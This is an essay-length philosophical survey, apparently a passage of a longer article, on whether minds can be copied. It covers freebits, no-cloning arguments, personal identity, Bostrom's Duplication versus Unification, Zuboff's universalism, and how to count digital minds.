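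Chance makes little difference to this argument. A replacement neuron might fire when the original would have stayed silent, and the person might then think or say something different. But the original could also have fired, so the person would have no sign that the replacement had caused the change. The argument still depends on the claim that a large change in experience could not go unnoticed. Someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue can reject this claim. Chalmers agrees that organisation is not enough for some properties, such as temperature, since a simulated fire has the organisation of a fire without being hot.

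Aaronson offers a dilemma to anyone who thinks that a functionally indistinguishable "digital doppelgänger" would not be the same person. If the difference is physical, either it lies in details that do not affect how the person functions, such as the exact state of individual molecules, or no sharp line separates those details from the ones that do. In the second case, it may be impossible to make the doppelgänger at all. The first option is hard to accept, because molecules in a living brain change state constantly without anyone becoming a different person. Shores reports a similar argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that the body replaces all its atoms in about half a lifetime, so only a pattern survives.

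These replies make it unlikely that a statistical copy with the right internal organisation would lack any ability, memory or character trait. They are less effective against someone who thinks a copy's history matters in itself. A person's brain replaces its atoms gradually while it keeps working, whereas a copy may start all at once from a recording.

Sandberg and Bostrom separate these questions in their list of goals. An "individual brain emulation" has to behave more like one particular brain than like any other. A "mind emulation" also has to produce the same kind of conscious experience, and a "personal identity emulation" has to be a genuine continuation of the original person. They say the last two involve philosophical criteria, and they do not examine them further. Even if the four steps succeed, they establish only what kind of thing the copy is, not whether it is the same individual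 or a second one with an experience of its own.

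## Arguments that minds cannot be copied

The four-step argument for a statistical copy assumes that the chance events in a brain have definite odds, which a copyist can reproduce. Aaronson's 2013 essay explores the possibility that some of these events have no odds. If so, the laws of physics might prevent anyone from copying a person or predicting their behavior even statistically. Aaronson offers this as a conjecture and writes in the abstract that "I myself remain skeptical" of it. Danko Georgiev makes the stronger claim that minds cannot be copied, arguing from the theorems of quantum information, and Andrew Knight has tried to prove the same claim in two ways.

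### Why quantum chance is not enough

According to an old argument against free will, every event is either determined by earlier events or random, and neither kind leaves room for freedom. Aaronson agrees that quantum randomness doesn't help, as his robot with the radioactive nuclei was meant to show. But he thinks the argument uses "random" both for events that follow definite odds and for events that have no definite odds and aren't determined by anything earlier. He calls the second kind of unpredictability "Knightian freedom". He tends to regard it as necessary for free will, and he sets aside the more metaphysical aspects of free will as possibly beyond science.

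The rules of quantum measurement do not allow Knightian freedom, because anyone who knows a system's quantum state can use them to calculate the exact odds of each outcome. However, these rules do not specify the universe's starting state. Aaronson therefore looks for freedom in the universe's starting conditions instead of in its laws, an idea he credits to Carl Hoefer, Cristi Stoica and Alan Turing.

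### What a freebit is

A freebit is a qubit whose quantum state is subject to Knightian uncertainty. One can only give a set of possible density matrices for it, with no odds for which is correct, whereas a qubit prepared by coin toss has a single density matrix. For a freebit, the chance of measuring 0 might lie between 20 and 70 percent, with no reason to prefer an estimate of 45 percent to one of 30.

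A copyist replacing this freebit would not know what odds to give the new qubit. If the copyist chose 45 percent, the copy's odds could be wrong by up to 25 percentage points, and no one could calculate how likely such a large error was. A freebit has to be one of a kind, because a copyist with many qubits in the same state could estimate the odds from them.

It also has to be a qubit. A predictor could read an ordinary bit without changing it, so the bit's value would be uncertain only because nobody had read it.

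Even a qubit does not prevent copying if the copyist knows which measurement is coming and makes it first. The argument therefore works only if no one can know in advance how the brain will use the freebit, or get to it before the brain does.

### Back to the early universe

A photon from a desk lamp is not a freebit, even if nobody has measured it, because the lamp's temperature and the position of its bulb determine the odds for any measurement on the photon. A radioactive atom is not a freebit either, because its odds of decay depend only on which isotope it is. Aaronson calls such facts a "past macroscopic determinant", meaning classical facts from a system's past that are enough to give the odds and that someone could in principle have recorded without disturbing anything.

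A freebit can have no such determinant in its past. Suppose a qubit in someone's brain got its state from a molecule, which got it from a photon, which came from a star. If classical facts about the molecule, the photon or the star were enough to calculate the qubit's odds, a predictor could use them. So the chain has to run back to the beginning of the universe, and nothing along it can have left a classical record of the relevant details. One possible source is the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation that has been travelling through space since the universe was about 380,000 years old.

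Only a limited region of space can have affected a person by now, because light from outside it has not had time to reach them. A predictor who knew that region's complete quantum state at some earlier time could calculate the person's odds and make a copy. If nobody can know that state, the ignorance has to go back to the initial state of the universe, which is why the chain has to be this long.

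If a choice depends on a freebit, one can say the choice helps settle what the initial state was. Influence on the past usually leads to paradoxes, such as a traveller who goes back and prevents their own birth. Aaronson's version avoids them because nobody has a record of the freebit before the choice, so the choice cannot contradict a known fact.

The microwave background poses a difficulty as a source of freebits. Physicists treat it as thermal radiation, and its temperature is enough to give a density matrix for each photon. If that matrix gives the true odds, the photons are not freebits. A supporter has to say that the matrix describes what people know, and that no correct probabilities apply to the actual initial state. No known observation could distinguish the two views.

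### How a brain might amplify a freebit

A freebit could affect a person's behaviour through a series of ordinary events. A photon from the early universe disturbs a molecule next to a sodium channel in a nerve cell, and the channel opens or stays shut depending on the result. If the cell is close to its threshold, this determines whether it fires, and the network then magnifies the difference until the person says one thing instead of another. Because the photon's state had no definite probabilities, the person's choice of words had none either.

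The freebit picture does not require the brain to be a quantum computer, and Aaronson denies that it is one. A quantum computer has to protect its superpositions while it calculates. In the freebit picture, the brain destroys each superposition as soon as it amplifies it, so it needs no long-lived quantum states of its own. Tegmark's calculation that neurons decohere almost instantly therefore counts against Orch OR but not against freebits, which only have to stay isolated until they reach the brain. Each freebit can be used only once, because amplifying it leaves classical records.

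The harder requirement is that freebits must change the odds of each behaviour, not just which behaviour occurs. A cubic centimetre of space contains about 400 photons of background radiation, while the same volume of a room at 20 degrees Celsius contains about 500 million thermal photons, along with air molecules and other sources of noise that disturb nerve cells. One extra photon can still change what eventually happens in a chaotic system. But if a freebit shifts a cell's voltage far less than noise with known odds does, a predictor could ignore the freebit and still give nearly correct odds.

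For Knightian freedom to matter, freebits would have to make up a substantial part of the brain's noise, or very many small influences would have to add up. Nobody has evidence of either. A supporter could reply that ordinary noise may not have definite odds either, since its causes also go back to the early universe. That is possible, but engineers and neuroscientists routinely predict the statistics of thermal noise from temperature alone, as one would expect if the noise had a past macroscopic determinant.

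### What would refute the conjecture

Aaronson names findings that would show he was wrong. The most direct would be a machine that scanned people harmlessly and then gave accurate odds for what they would do. Neuroscientists could also refute the conjecture by finding recordable causes for all the microscopic events that the brain amplifies. In *Scott Aaronson on free will*, an online discussion of the essay, he gives noise in sodium channels as an example of what to study. A physical law that gave definite odds for the initial state of the universe would also leave no room for freebits.

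The conjecture would be harder to confirm, because even if all attempts at prediction failed, the reason might be that brains are complicated and instruments are poor. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* adds that a computer could predict most of a person's decisions if the mind is mostly classical, so the importance of the no-cloning theorem depends on how strongly quantum effects act in the brain. It also notes that Aaronson admits a predictable person could still be free.

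Another objection is that the weather also magnifies microscopic events, yet nobody thinks a thunderstorm has free will. Aaronson can accept that storms may be unpredictable in the same way, because he never says that unpredictability is enough for free will. A stronger version of the objection replaces the weather with an intelligent machine.

### The gerbil objection

One objection compares a brain with freebits to a deterministic AI program that anyone can copy. Whenever the program rates two options equally, it uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to break the tie. If the gerbil's movements have no definite odds, neither do the program's decisions. Yet few people would say that the gerbil had given the program free will or made it a being that cannot be copied. According to the objection, the brain would be no different, because its neurons would do the thinking, like the program,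 and its microscopic noise would only break ties, like the gerbil.

Aaronson replies that the program, which contains all the intelligence, is separate from the gerbil, which contains all the Knightian uncertainty. An engineer can copy the program and connect the copy to another gerbil without losing anything that matters to how it thinks. The engineer can also work out beforehand how the program would respond to every possible movement of the gerbil. If the program will face ten ties and the gerbil can go left or right each time, a computer can list all 1,024 possible futures.

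It may be impossible to separate a brain's thinking from its noise in this way. Aaronson asks whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", a level of description that includes everything relevant to memory and thought, while everything smaller acts only as a source of random numbers with fixed odds. If it does, the brain is like the program with the gerbil, and a copyist needs only the layer and a new source of noise. If it doesn't, a scan must either leave out something that matters or copy unknown quantum states, which the no-cloning theorem forbids.

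Noise can enter the brain in many places and still be separable from the computation. Nolte and colleagues supplied random numbers to about 36 million simulated synapses, which kept the source of noise separate from the rest of the model. To prevent this separation in a brain, the microscopic details would have to do something that fresh random numbers cannot, such as preserve information about the person's past in a quantum state or behave in ways that have no definite odds. There is no good evidence for long-lived quantum memory in the brain, and the freebit picture already assumes that definite odds are absent.

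The reply therefore succeeds as a defence, because nobody has shown that the brain has a clean layer, but it adds no evidence for the conjecture. It also shifts the dispute from cosmology to neuroscience. If neuroscientists found a clean layer, the origin of the noise would hardly matter, since even a genuine freebit would only break ties.

### Whether copyable minds would ask the same questions

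Part of the appeal of the freebit picture is that minds could not be copied, which would remove some strange questions. If a computer runs a mind three times and takes a majority vote to guard against errors, is there one conscious being or three? If someone threatens to torture a thousand copies of you, should you assume you are probably one of the copies?

In the online discussion, a critic whom Aaronson addresses as Wei argued that this is a poor reason to believe that people cannot be copied. If someone built a simulated child from Aaronson's genes and gave it an upbringing like his, it would grow up puzzled by the same questions. It could not answer them by saying that it was impossible to copy, because that would be false. There must therefore be some other answer, so the puzzles are not a reason to think that people cannot be copied.

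Aaronson compared this to the idea that he might be a character in a novel. The character would say everything he says, for the same reasons, but Aaronson thought he could still assume that his world is real when he does physics. He also thought Wei's argument took for granted that a copyable simulation has experiences. He suggested that it might be a sign that a program has no experiences if someone can run it in encrypted form, run it backwards, or follow its steps with pen and paper. He stressed that he did not know whether this was right.

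Wei then asked whether, if someone copied a mind and added freebits to only one of the two versions, each version could tell by introspection which it was. Aaronson said no, and that only studying the brain's physics could help. Wei replied that this would settle whether biological humans can be copied, but a person who might be a simulation still wouldn't know whether the result applied to them. Aaronson answered that everyone has to reason from the best theories available, as with any other scientific question.

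Wei is right that the puzzlement is not evidence for or against copyability, because a mind would be puzzled whether or not anyone could copy it. Aaronson's answer shows only that it is reasonable to explore the assumption. To remove the puzzles completely, he would also need to show that copyable minds have no experiences. Otherwise the same questions would arise for those minds, and he accepts that this might happen in a future full of them.

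### What Aaronson has said since

In *Can computers become conscious?*, a May 2016 talk replying to Roger Penrose, Aaronson extended the idea from freedom to consciousness. He suggested that, besides carrying out the right computation, a conscious being might have to keep irreversibly amplifying microscopic details that had gone unrecorded since the early universe.

The basic equations of quantum theory can run backwards, so the irreversibility of measurement needs explaining. When someone sees the result of a measurement, information about it leaks into the surroundings and soon escapes from the Earth as light. Undoing the measurement would require recovering all that light. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, most of the light will travel too far ever to return. Aaronson notes that his picture would be false if the expansion turned out not to be speeding up.

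On this view, neither a giant table of responses nor a crowd of people imitating a brain by passing slips of paper would be conscious. A Boltzmann brain, which forms by chance from random particles in the distant future, would not be conscious either, because it would lack the right connection to the early universe. If an experimenter kept a person in a controlled superposition, that person would not be conscious during the experiment.

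Under the proposal, whether a being is conscious today may depend on whether its light comes back in billions of years, an odd consequence that Aaronson partly acknowledges. If aliens had surrounded the solar system with perfect mirrors, the light could in principle return, so people on Earth would not count as conscious, even though they would behave and describe their experiences just as they do now. Aaronson considers this tolerable because no ordinary physical question depends on knowing who is conscious. But it means that no experiment on a brain could confirm the proposal.

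Four months later, Aaronson (2016), in *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, compared people in the freebit picture to quantum copy-protected software. In that picture, future machines might make extremely realistic copies of a person, but the copies would always lack some microscopic details, perhaps enough that the person's experience would not carry over. He again rejected the idea that the brain is a quantum computer, and he said of his own proposal, "I don't know if that's true or not".

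Aaronson returned to the subject in February 2024 in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, where he suggested that people may be special partly because, unlike AI programs, they cannot be backed up, rewound or run again. He remains cautious about the physics, and later included "the relevance (or not)" of the no-cloning theorem to consciousness in a list of interview topics. In a comment on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Vanessa Kosoy called the link between human specialness and unpredictability odd. One reason to agree with her is that people often admire choices that follow predictably from someone's knowledge and values.

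### Georgiev's argument from quantum no-go theorems

Danko Georgiev (2013), in *Quantum No-Go Theorems and Consciousness*, rejects the view that a mind is a classical state of the brain. He argues that classical physics would leave a mind with no power to affect anything and would make free will an illusion. He proposes that mental states are quantum states of something in the brain, and then applies no-go theorems, which are proofs that certain things are impossible. With the steps written out, the argument about copying is:

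1. A conscious mind is something physical.
2. The physical thing is a quantum state in the brain, and not merely some feature that one could observe by measuring it.
3. No process can copy an unknown quantum state.
4. So no process can copy a mind.

Many scientists accept the first step of this argument, and the third is a theorem. The second step, that experience depends on the brain's full quantum state, still needs support, and wanting to avoid a classical account of free will is not evidence for it. If a mind instead depends on its brain in the way that data depends on a memory chip, the theorem doesn't rule out copying the mind, because engineers can copy the data without cloning the chip's quantum state.

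People's reports of their own experiences also limit how far the theorem can rule out copying those experiences. Suppose tasting tea corresponded to the state 0 in some part of the brain, and tasting coffee to the plus state. If the two states are equally likely, no physical process can tell them apart correctly more than about 85 percent of the time. Speaking is a physical process, so nobody could report which drink they were tasting more accurately than that. If people are right 99.9 percent of the time, the overlap of the two states can be at most about 0.06. A copier designed for two states that are this easy to distinguish can also copy them easily.

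A device that copies the brain states for tasting tea and tasting coffee would spoil a superposition of the two, but decoherence destroys such superpositions almost at once anyway, because the states that lead a person to say "tea" or "coffee" differ in the firing of many neurons. The no-cloning theorem therefore prevents the copying of a difference in experience only if nobody could reliably report that difference, even in a note to themselves.

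Georgiev might accept this. In later work he argues that the inner quality of an experience cannot be put into a message. He explains this with Holevo's theorem, which shows that nobody can extract more than *n* ordinary bits from *n* qubits, even though describing their state may take far more. If he is right, a copy could remember everything the original remembered and describe every taste and pain in the same words, but differ in a quality that no description captures. Neither the copyist nor the copy's friends could detect the difference, and the copy itself would say that nothing was missing.

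Someone could defend the second step by finding quantum states in the brain that affect experience, but the evidence for long-lived states is weak. If the states last only a trillionth of a second, the mind's exact state constantly changes. A supporter would then have to explain why a copy must match a state that the original is about to lose.

### Knight's claim that a conscious state fixes its own history

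In *Killing Science Fiction* (2019), Andrew Knight tries to prove that nobody can copy or repeat a conscious state. He assumes that consciousness arises from an underlying physical state. He then argues for what he calls the Unique History Theorem, according to which every conscious state determines the one path that led to it from an earlier conscious state.

As a person lives, many quantum events that could have gone differently turn out one way, and the person's conscious state becomes correlated with the results. Someone who sees a detector flash is in a different state from someone who sees it stay dark. Knight holds that such correlations can only increase, so two different histories can never lead to the same conscious state. If so, a copy fresh from a machine could not have the same conscious state as the original, because its history would be different. A digital simulation could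 not have it either, because anyone can run a program to the same state twice.

This claim is much stronger than the no-cloning theorem, which allows two systems to be in the same state because someone prepared both by the same procedure, or by chance. Knight claims that a conscious state could not recur under any circumstances.

The argument depends on the premise that correlations never disappear, but people forget. Suppose a woman watches 20 coin tosses on Monday and has completely forgotten the results by the following year. Traces of the results may remain in light that has left the Earth and in slightly warmer air, but those traces are outside her head. There is no reason why her brain could not be in the same state after a different sequence of tosses.

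A finite brain cannot avoid this kind of loss. A system with 20 bits of storage has 1,048,576 possible states, but 21 coin tosses have twice as many possible sequences, so at least two sequences must leave the system in the same state. A brain has far more capacity, but an estimate based on the entropy of water limits its molecules to roughly 10²⁷ bits. They collide about 10³⁷ times a second, so if each collision had even two possible outcomes, a record of the outcomes would exceed that capacity in less than a billionth of a second.

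Knight could say that only events connected with consciousness count. There are far fewer of those, but a correlation that can only grow will eventually fill any finite store, and forgetting shows that the brain does not keep everything. He could also say that the correlations need not be inside the brain. A conscious state would then include its relations to the outside world, such as the fact that a particular flash caused a particular memory. That definition makes the claim about unique histories true, but only by making the history part of what "the same conscious state" means. It no longer follows that a copy's experience would differ from the original's.

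Knight's first assumption makes the problem worse. If consciousness depends only on the present physical state, two brains in the same physical state must have the same conscious state, whatever happened to them before. He therefore needs a physical reason why two brains with different histories can never be in the same state, and finite storage makes such a reason implausible.

### Knight's argument from relativity

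Knight's second argument, which he made in 2020 and returned to in 2025, uses the principle that no influence can travel faster than light. He discusses a puzzle that Penrose published in 1989. A machine makes an exact copy of a traveller. The copy is on another planet, and someone decides not to destroy the original. Penrose asks whether the traveller's awareness would then be in two places at once.

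Suppose machines on Earth and Mars each produce a copy of the same woman from a recording, within a minute of each other. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between the planets, so nothing that happens at one machine can affect the other during that minute. If a conscious state can be copied, the woman must survive as both copies, as one of them, or as neither.

Each option seems to have a problem. If she continues as only one copy, something must prevent the other from also being her, although no signal can pass between them in time. If she would continue as a single copy but continues as neither when there are two, the machine on Mars can instantly prevent her survival on Earth. If she continues as both, one consciousness seems to be in two places, with no signal that could unite its experiences. According to the argument, copying a conscious state must therefore be impossible.

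Relativity creates difficulties for the first two options if there is a physical fact about which copy she is, but it creates none for the third. The copy on Earth sees Earth, the copy on Mars sees Mars, and neither knows what the other is experiencing. Both remember the woman's past because they came from the same recording, so no signal has to pass between the planets.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that two copies who both continue her life must share a single stream of experience. That assumption is a claim about personal identity and does not come from relativity. Someone who believes that one person can have two separate futures will reject it. We could make the same argument about a computer program by asking whether its run continues on both machines, on one or on neither. Engineers would answer "both", and nobody would conclude that programs cannot be copied.

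*Eleven Identical Brains Reveal a Non-Copyable Component of Conscious Identity* (2026) argues that if several physically identical brains exist at once, the original consciousness cannot be in all of them without losing its unity, and concludes that some component of identity cannot be copied. This conclusion depends on assuming that a person's consciousness cannot divide. If it can divide, eleven identical brains would have eleven streams of experience with the same remembered past.

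Relativity rules out treating the first copy to wake as the real woman. When two events are this far apart in space and this close in time, their order depends on how the observer is moving. Observers in two passing spacecraft could disagree about whether the copy on Earth or the copy on Mars woke first, and both would be correct.

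## Whether an indistinguishable copy is the same mind or a second one

Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two new coins may be qualitatively identical, but they are not numerically identical, because you can spend one and keep the other. The four-step argument for a statistical copy is only about likeness.

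Whether a copy is the same person is a separate question from whether it preserves what matters in survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a person could have what matters in survival without numerical identity. Suppose a woman on Earth learns that she is about to die but that an exact copy of her is alive on Mars. She might regard the copy as a different individual and still think its survival is nearly as good as her own, or she might find no comfort in it.

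### Whether atoms can mark the original

In *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against identifying the original person as the one made of the original atoms. He imagines two helium atoms in a balloon instantly changing places. In quantum theory, the arrangement after the swap is the same as before, and there is no fact about which atom is which. If the atoms were tiny billiard balls, the swap would produce a new arrangement that only looked like the old one.

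Whether swapping two identical particles produces a new arrangement affects what experimenters observe. If two billiard balls each fall at random into one of two boxes, they land in different boxes half the time, because two of the four equally likely arrangements have one ball in each box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) explains that two particles of one broad class, which includes helium-4 atoms, have only three equally likely arrangements: both in the left box, both in the right, or one in each. Swapping the particles does not produce a fourth, so the chance of finding one in each box is a third.

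Yudkowsky concludes that nobody stays the same person by keeping the same atoms. He adds that a brain's full quantum state changes so fast that it soon has no overlap with its earlier state. He says "continuity of information" is what lasts from one moment to the next.

The argument works against atoms with invisible name tags, but it does not make an original and a copy one thing, because they are in different places. Dieks, in *Particles, Statistics and Identity in Quantum Theory*, considers two electrons far apart, one in state ψ on the left and one in state φ on the right. Quantum theory requires their joint state to be

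(1/√2) [ψ(1)φ(2) − φ(1)ψ(2)]

The states ψ and φ can each pick out a particular electron, but the labels 1 and 2 cannot, because each label is linked equally to left and right. Dieks says there is one electron on the left and one on the right. In his view, particles have identities whenever physical differences distinguish them, as happens in everyday conditions. Two brains on different planets easily meet that standard.

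Indistinguishable copies can also differ in their histories. *The Twin Vantage Point Paradox* (2017) describes exact twins in San Diego and Los Angeles, and a scientist who may have swapped them and now plans to torture one. Someone who thinks that identity follows the body would choose which twin to spare based on whether the swap took place. According to the paper, this view is hard to defend scientifically, because the final state of the universe is the same either way. But Dieks points out that if the swap involved moving things, a film of it would show the difference. Physically moving the twins would leave traces elsewhere, even if it left none in their brains.

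Yudkowsky also claims, in *Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity*, that modern physics makes it obvious that uploading a mind to a computer preserves identity. This does not follow from the argument about atoms. A computer chip contains different kinds of atom from a brain, in a different arrangement, so swapping the two would change the universe. A reader also commented on the page that physics does not rule out a view on which a person has to move continuously through space. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the further premise that only the information matters, which physics does not establish.

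### One experience or two

If two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, there might be two experiences, or only one with two physical bases. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He treats the number of persons as a separate question, since one person might have two experiences at once, or two persons might share one.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly on moral grounds. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so its pain is no reason not to make the copy. He finds this hard to believe. The problem is worse in an infinite universe, where chance would produce every possible brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody there could ever cause a pain that did not already exist. Duplication leaves some difficulties about infinite amounts of pain, but it allows an act to cause an experience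 that would not otherwise have occurred.

His other main argument is that if Unification is true, we could learn little from observations. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will get 3.1 degrees because of a fault or a delusion. We can still trust our result, because far more observers see the true value than a false one. But under Unification, each exact kind of experience counts only once, however many brains have it, so mistaken experiences would be as common as correct ones.

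Unification also implies that whether a brain produces experience of its own can depend on distant events. It could begin to do so at 10:32 p.m., when it entered a state that existed nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it entered one that had already occurred in another galaxy. These arguments make a good case for Duplication, though the moral one will not persuade someone who thinks facts about experience need not fit our moral views.

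### Where a second experience begins

Bostrom next asks when one experience becomes two. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines one made of thick copper wires, running a simulated mind in a simulated world. An engineer splits every wire lengthwise in three stages:

1. The engineer imagines a flat surface running along the middle of the wire, which no current happens to cross.
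2. The engineer slides a thin insulating sheet into that surface.
3. The engineer moves the two halves far apart.

Bostrom's thought experiment ends with two computers running the same program. He concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because imagining a surface between the halves changes nothing and the last stage only separates parts that already work independently. The insulation doesn't alter how the current flows, but it does alter what would happen if something went wrong. Before it goes in, current could get round a blockage in the upper half by crossing into the lower half, but afterwards it can't.

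If the engineer insulates one part of the computer at a time, the second experience appears in pieces. Duplicating a single logic gate, which does one tiny step of a calculation, creates no experience. Duplicating a large enough section for long enough creates a second copy of whatever experience that section would produce by itself.

The case is harder if the insulation leaks at random. Suppose each of 20 insulators has an even chance of blocking the current at any given step. About once in a million steps, all 20 will block it by chance, and the two halves will work as separate computers for that step. If this happens at every step of a run, it is unclear whether the second computer is real or just a series of accidents that looks like one.

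### Experience from unreliable parts

Rejecting Duplication does not remove this doubt, because it also arises with a single computer. Bostrom describes logic gates that follow their rule 95 percent of the time and otherwise give a random output, which is right half the time by luck. In a run of 100 steps, the chance that every output is right is about 8 percent, but the chance that no gate malfunctions is only about 0.6 percent. So in more than nine out of ten runs where every output is right, at least one gate was right by luck.

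Bostrom suggests that a run carries out the program if no gate malfunctions, but only imitates it if some gates malfunction and happen to give the right outputs anyway. This distinction depends on each gate having a reliable mechanism that sometimes stops working by chance.

He then removes the core, so that each gate is random by nature and gives the correct output with probability, say, 0.99. He considers a series of such computers, from perfectly reliable to completely random, that all happen to complete the program correctly. The reliable one has the experience and the completely random one does not. Lower reliability affects all parts of the experience equally, so it can't disappear piece by piece. Bostrom also finds it implausible that a tiny change in reliability could eliminate the whole experience. He concludes that the amount of experience falls gradually, so that a computer might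 produce 0.85 of a mind.

Bostrom says that 0.3 units of a pain is less pain than one unit in the same sense that one person in pain is less pain than two people in the same pain. A person would not notice a fall in quantity alone, because the experience would not become dimmer or vaguer. This weakens Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement of neurons, which assumes that people would notice if their experience faded.

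The inference to fractions is questionable. Removing grains from a heap of sand eventually leaves no heap, and there is no exact point at which this happens, but nobody describes a stage in between as 0.85 of a heap. Bostrom admits that one could call the middle cases indeterminate instead, but replies that fractions would describe them more precisely.

The idea also applies less directly to brains than it may seem. A gate that gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred is unreliable because its designer wanted the right answer every time. A synapse that releases transmitter 10 percent of the time isn't unreliable in this sense, since that rate may be part of how the brain works. If chance is part of the process, a copy with the same odds carries it out as well as the original. Chance would reduce the copy's amount of experience only if it does the same in brains generally.

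### Zuboff's single subject

Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, defends the opposite view. He imagines your brain and an exact duplicate at the two ends of an operating table, receiving the same signals. A scientist swaps a quarter of one for the matching quarter of the other, without disturbing their activity. You seem to stay where you are, since three-quarters of your brain has not moved. The scientist then swaps the remaining quarters one at a time, and you don't seem to change places at any stage.

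Yet the result is the same as if the scientist had swapped the two whole brains, in which case you would have moved. Only the history is different, and Zuboff doubts that history could decide where you are. He concludes that there was one experience and one subject all along, present in both brains. He compares an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has two books but only one novel and one Huck.

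Bostrom answers that each brain has its own experience throughout, whichever one we call the original. This seems right about the number of experiences. If engineers swapped all the parts between two running servers, they might disagree about which server was which, but two computations would have been running the whole time.

Zuboff also has a statistical argument. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm cell out of about 200 million reached the egg, and the same thing happened for each of your ancestors. He compares this to finding a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely if the coins are two-headed than if they are fair. In the same way, he argues, your existence is far more likely if any conscious being would have been you. Closer to Truth's *Zuboff’s Universalism* reports that in 2024 he still considered this kind of reasoning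 the logic behind all empirical discovery.

A weakness of the comparison is that whoever finds the coins would also have been there to see tails, but if another sperm had fertilized the egg, there would have been no earlier "you" to miss out. The argument requires someone whose chances of existing we can assess before they exist, and a critic can deny that there is any such person.

### When chance separates the copies

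Bostrom's two computers stay in identical states because they are deterministic and run identical simulated worlds. But chance would soon make two copies of a brain diverge, as it did in Nolte and colleagues' simulated cortex.

If Duplication is true, there are two experiences both before and after the brains diverge, and the divergence only changes how alike they are. If Unification is true, one experience becomes two as soon as the difference between the brains affects what they consciously experience, which may be later than the first difference in their synapses. So even under Unification, copying a brain in pain would soon add to the total amount of pain.

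In a puzzle that Aaronson adapts from Bostrom, an experimenter tosses a fair coin while a woman is unconscious. If it lands tails, she wakes alone in a white room. If it lands heads, a thousand of her wake, one in a white room and 999 in identical blue rooms. She wakes in a white room and wonders how the coin fell. If she reasons as though she could have been any of the people who woke, heads gave her a one in a thousand chance of seeing white, so tails is about 99.9 percent likely.

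Suppose she accepts Unification and counts experiences instead of people. At first, the 999 people in blue rooms share one experience, so heads produces only two experiences, one blue and one white. Seeing white then makes tails only 67 percent likely. As random events in the blue-room brains make their experiences differ, the number of blue experiences rises towards 999, and her confidence in tails should rise towards 99.9 percent, even though she has learned nothing new. She could avoid this by assuming from the start that a coin result is more likely the more experiences it produces, which keeps the odds even throughout. But the problem would return in the version where every room is white, because a thousand copies would count as one experience when they first woke and as a thousand soon after.

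Zuboff accepts that the two brains' experiences diverge but denies that this creates a second subject. If one brain feels a jab in the back while the other hears a pleasant voice, he thinks you have both experiences, although neither brain has access to the other's. To make this plausible, he describes someone who temporarily disconnects the two halves of their brain so that one half can enjoy a concert while the other studies something dull. He thinks the person must do both, because either half alone would be enough for them to survive.

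Zuboff argues that immediacy alone makes an experience yours. Since every experience has it, he concludes that all conscious beings are one person. He supports this with experiments on patients whose brain halves surgeons had disconnected. When the word "spoon" appeared only to the right half, the patient would say they had seen nothing, but could then pick out a spoon with the left hand. On Zuboff's view, a woman and her copy remain the same person however much they diverge, but she has no special reason to care about the copy, since a stranger is equally her.

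### Counting digital minds

The same problem arises in practice with AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes an AI agent that launches seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and discusses whether there is now one agent or seventeen. One could count models, instances or groups with a common goal. According to the paper, behaviour is a poor guide because two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals.

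*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, considered whether to give participants a rule for telling one digital mind from another. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that individuals are hard to count when people can clone or fork the systems, or run several models on the same hardware. It describes estimating the total amount of computation as one alternative.

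We can count computation without deciding who is who, but Bostrom's question remains. A thousand identical runs involve a thousand times as much computation as one, so anyone who treats the total as a measure of experience is assuming Duplication. Even if Duplication is true, the total can be misleading. If every gate in a computer is duplicated and each pair's outputs are merged immediately, the computer performs twice as many operations, but according to Bostrom it has only one mind.

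### Who survives the copying

Philosophers disagree about which later person, if any, continues the life of someone who has been copied. In *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, Wiley (2023) lists several of the main theories and defends branching identity, the view that one person can continue as two.

| View | Who continues if the original lives on | Who continues if the original dies during copying |
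|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | The person in the original body | Nobody |
| Psychological continuity without branching | Neither | The copy |
| Closest continuer | Whoever is most like the earlier person | The copy |
| Branching identity | Both | The copy |
| Zuboff's universalism | Both, and every other conscious being | The copy, and every other conscious being |

According to psychological continuity theories, a person survives through a chain of memories, intentions and character. Most versions rule out survival when the chain branches, because two people in different places cannot both be numerically identical to one earlier person without being identical to each other. A machine on Mars could then end a woman's existence on Earth by copying her, as in Knight's puzzle. The closest-continuer view has trouble with chance, since random events after the copying may determine whether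 the original or the copy stays more like the earlier person.

Wiley disputes the common belief that a person whose brain is scanned without harm stays in the old body while a stranger wakes in the new one. People usually defend this belief by saying "you will still be looking out of your own eyes", but Wiley objects that this use of "you" already assumes that the identity belongs to the old body. The uploaded person will also remember going in for the scan, and will find themselves somewhere else. Identity doesn't depend on feeling that one has stayed in place, since a child carried to bed asleep wakes in another room as the same child.

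This shows that how things seem to the two people afterwards can't settle the matter. Someone could still favour the old body for a different reason, such as its unbroken physical history.

In Wiley's account, a person is a type, like a novel, and each body is an instance of it. Immediately after copying, there is one type with two instances. Once their states differ, there are two types, equally descended from the first. Chance therefore affects how many people there are, because the copies remain one type for as long as their random events match. If people are counted by their bodies instead, there are two from the start.

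The blog post *Mind uploading does speed matter* (2015) presents the view that a person is one particular run, like a single playing of a computer game. Someone who later reproduces every move has played a second, identical game rather than continued the first, so on this view even a perfect replay would not bring anyone back. Supporters have to say what ends a run. A virtual machine can stop for a week and resume in another building, and most engineers would call that the same run. If a mind could do this too, it would be hard to explain why starting the same record on two machines should produce two new people, neither of them the original.

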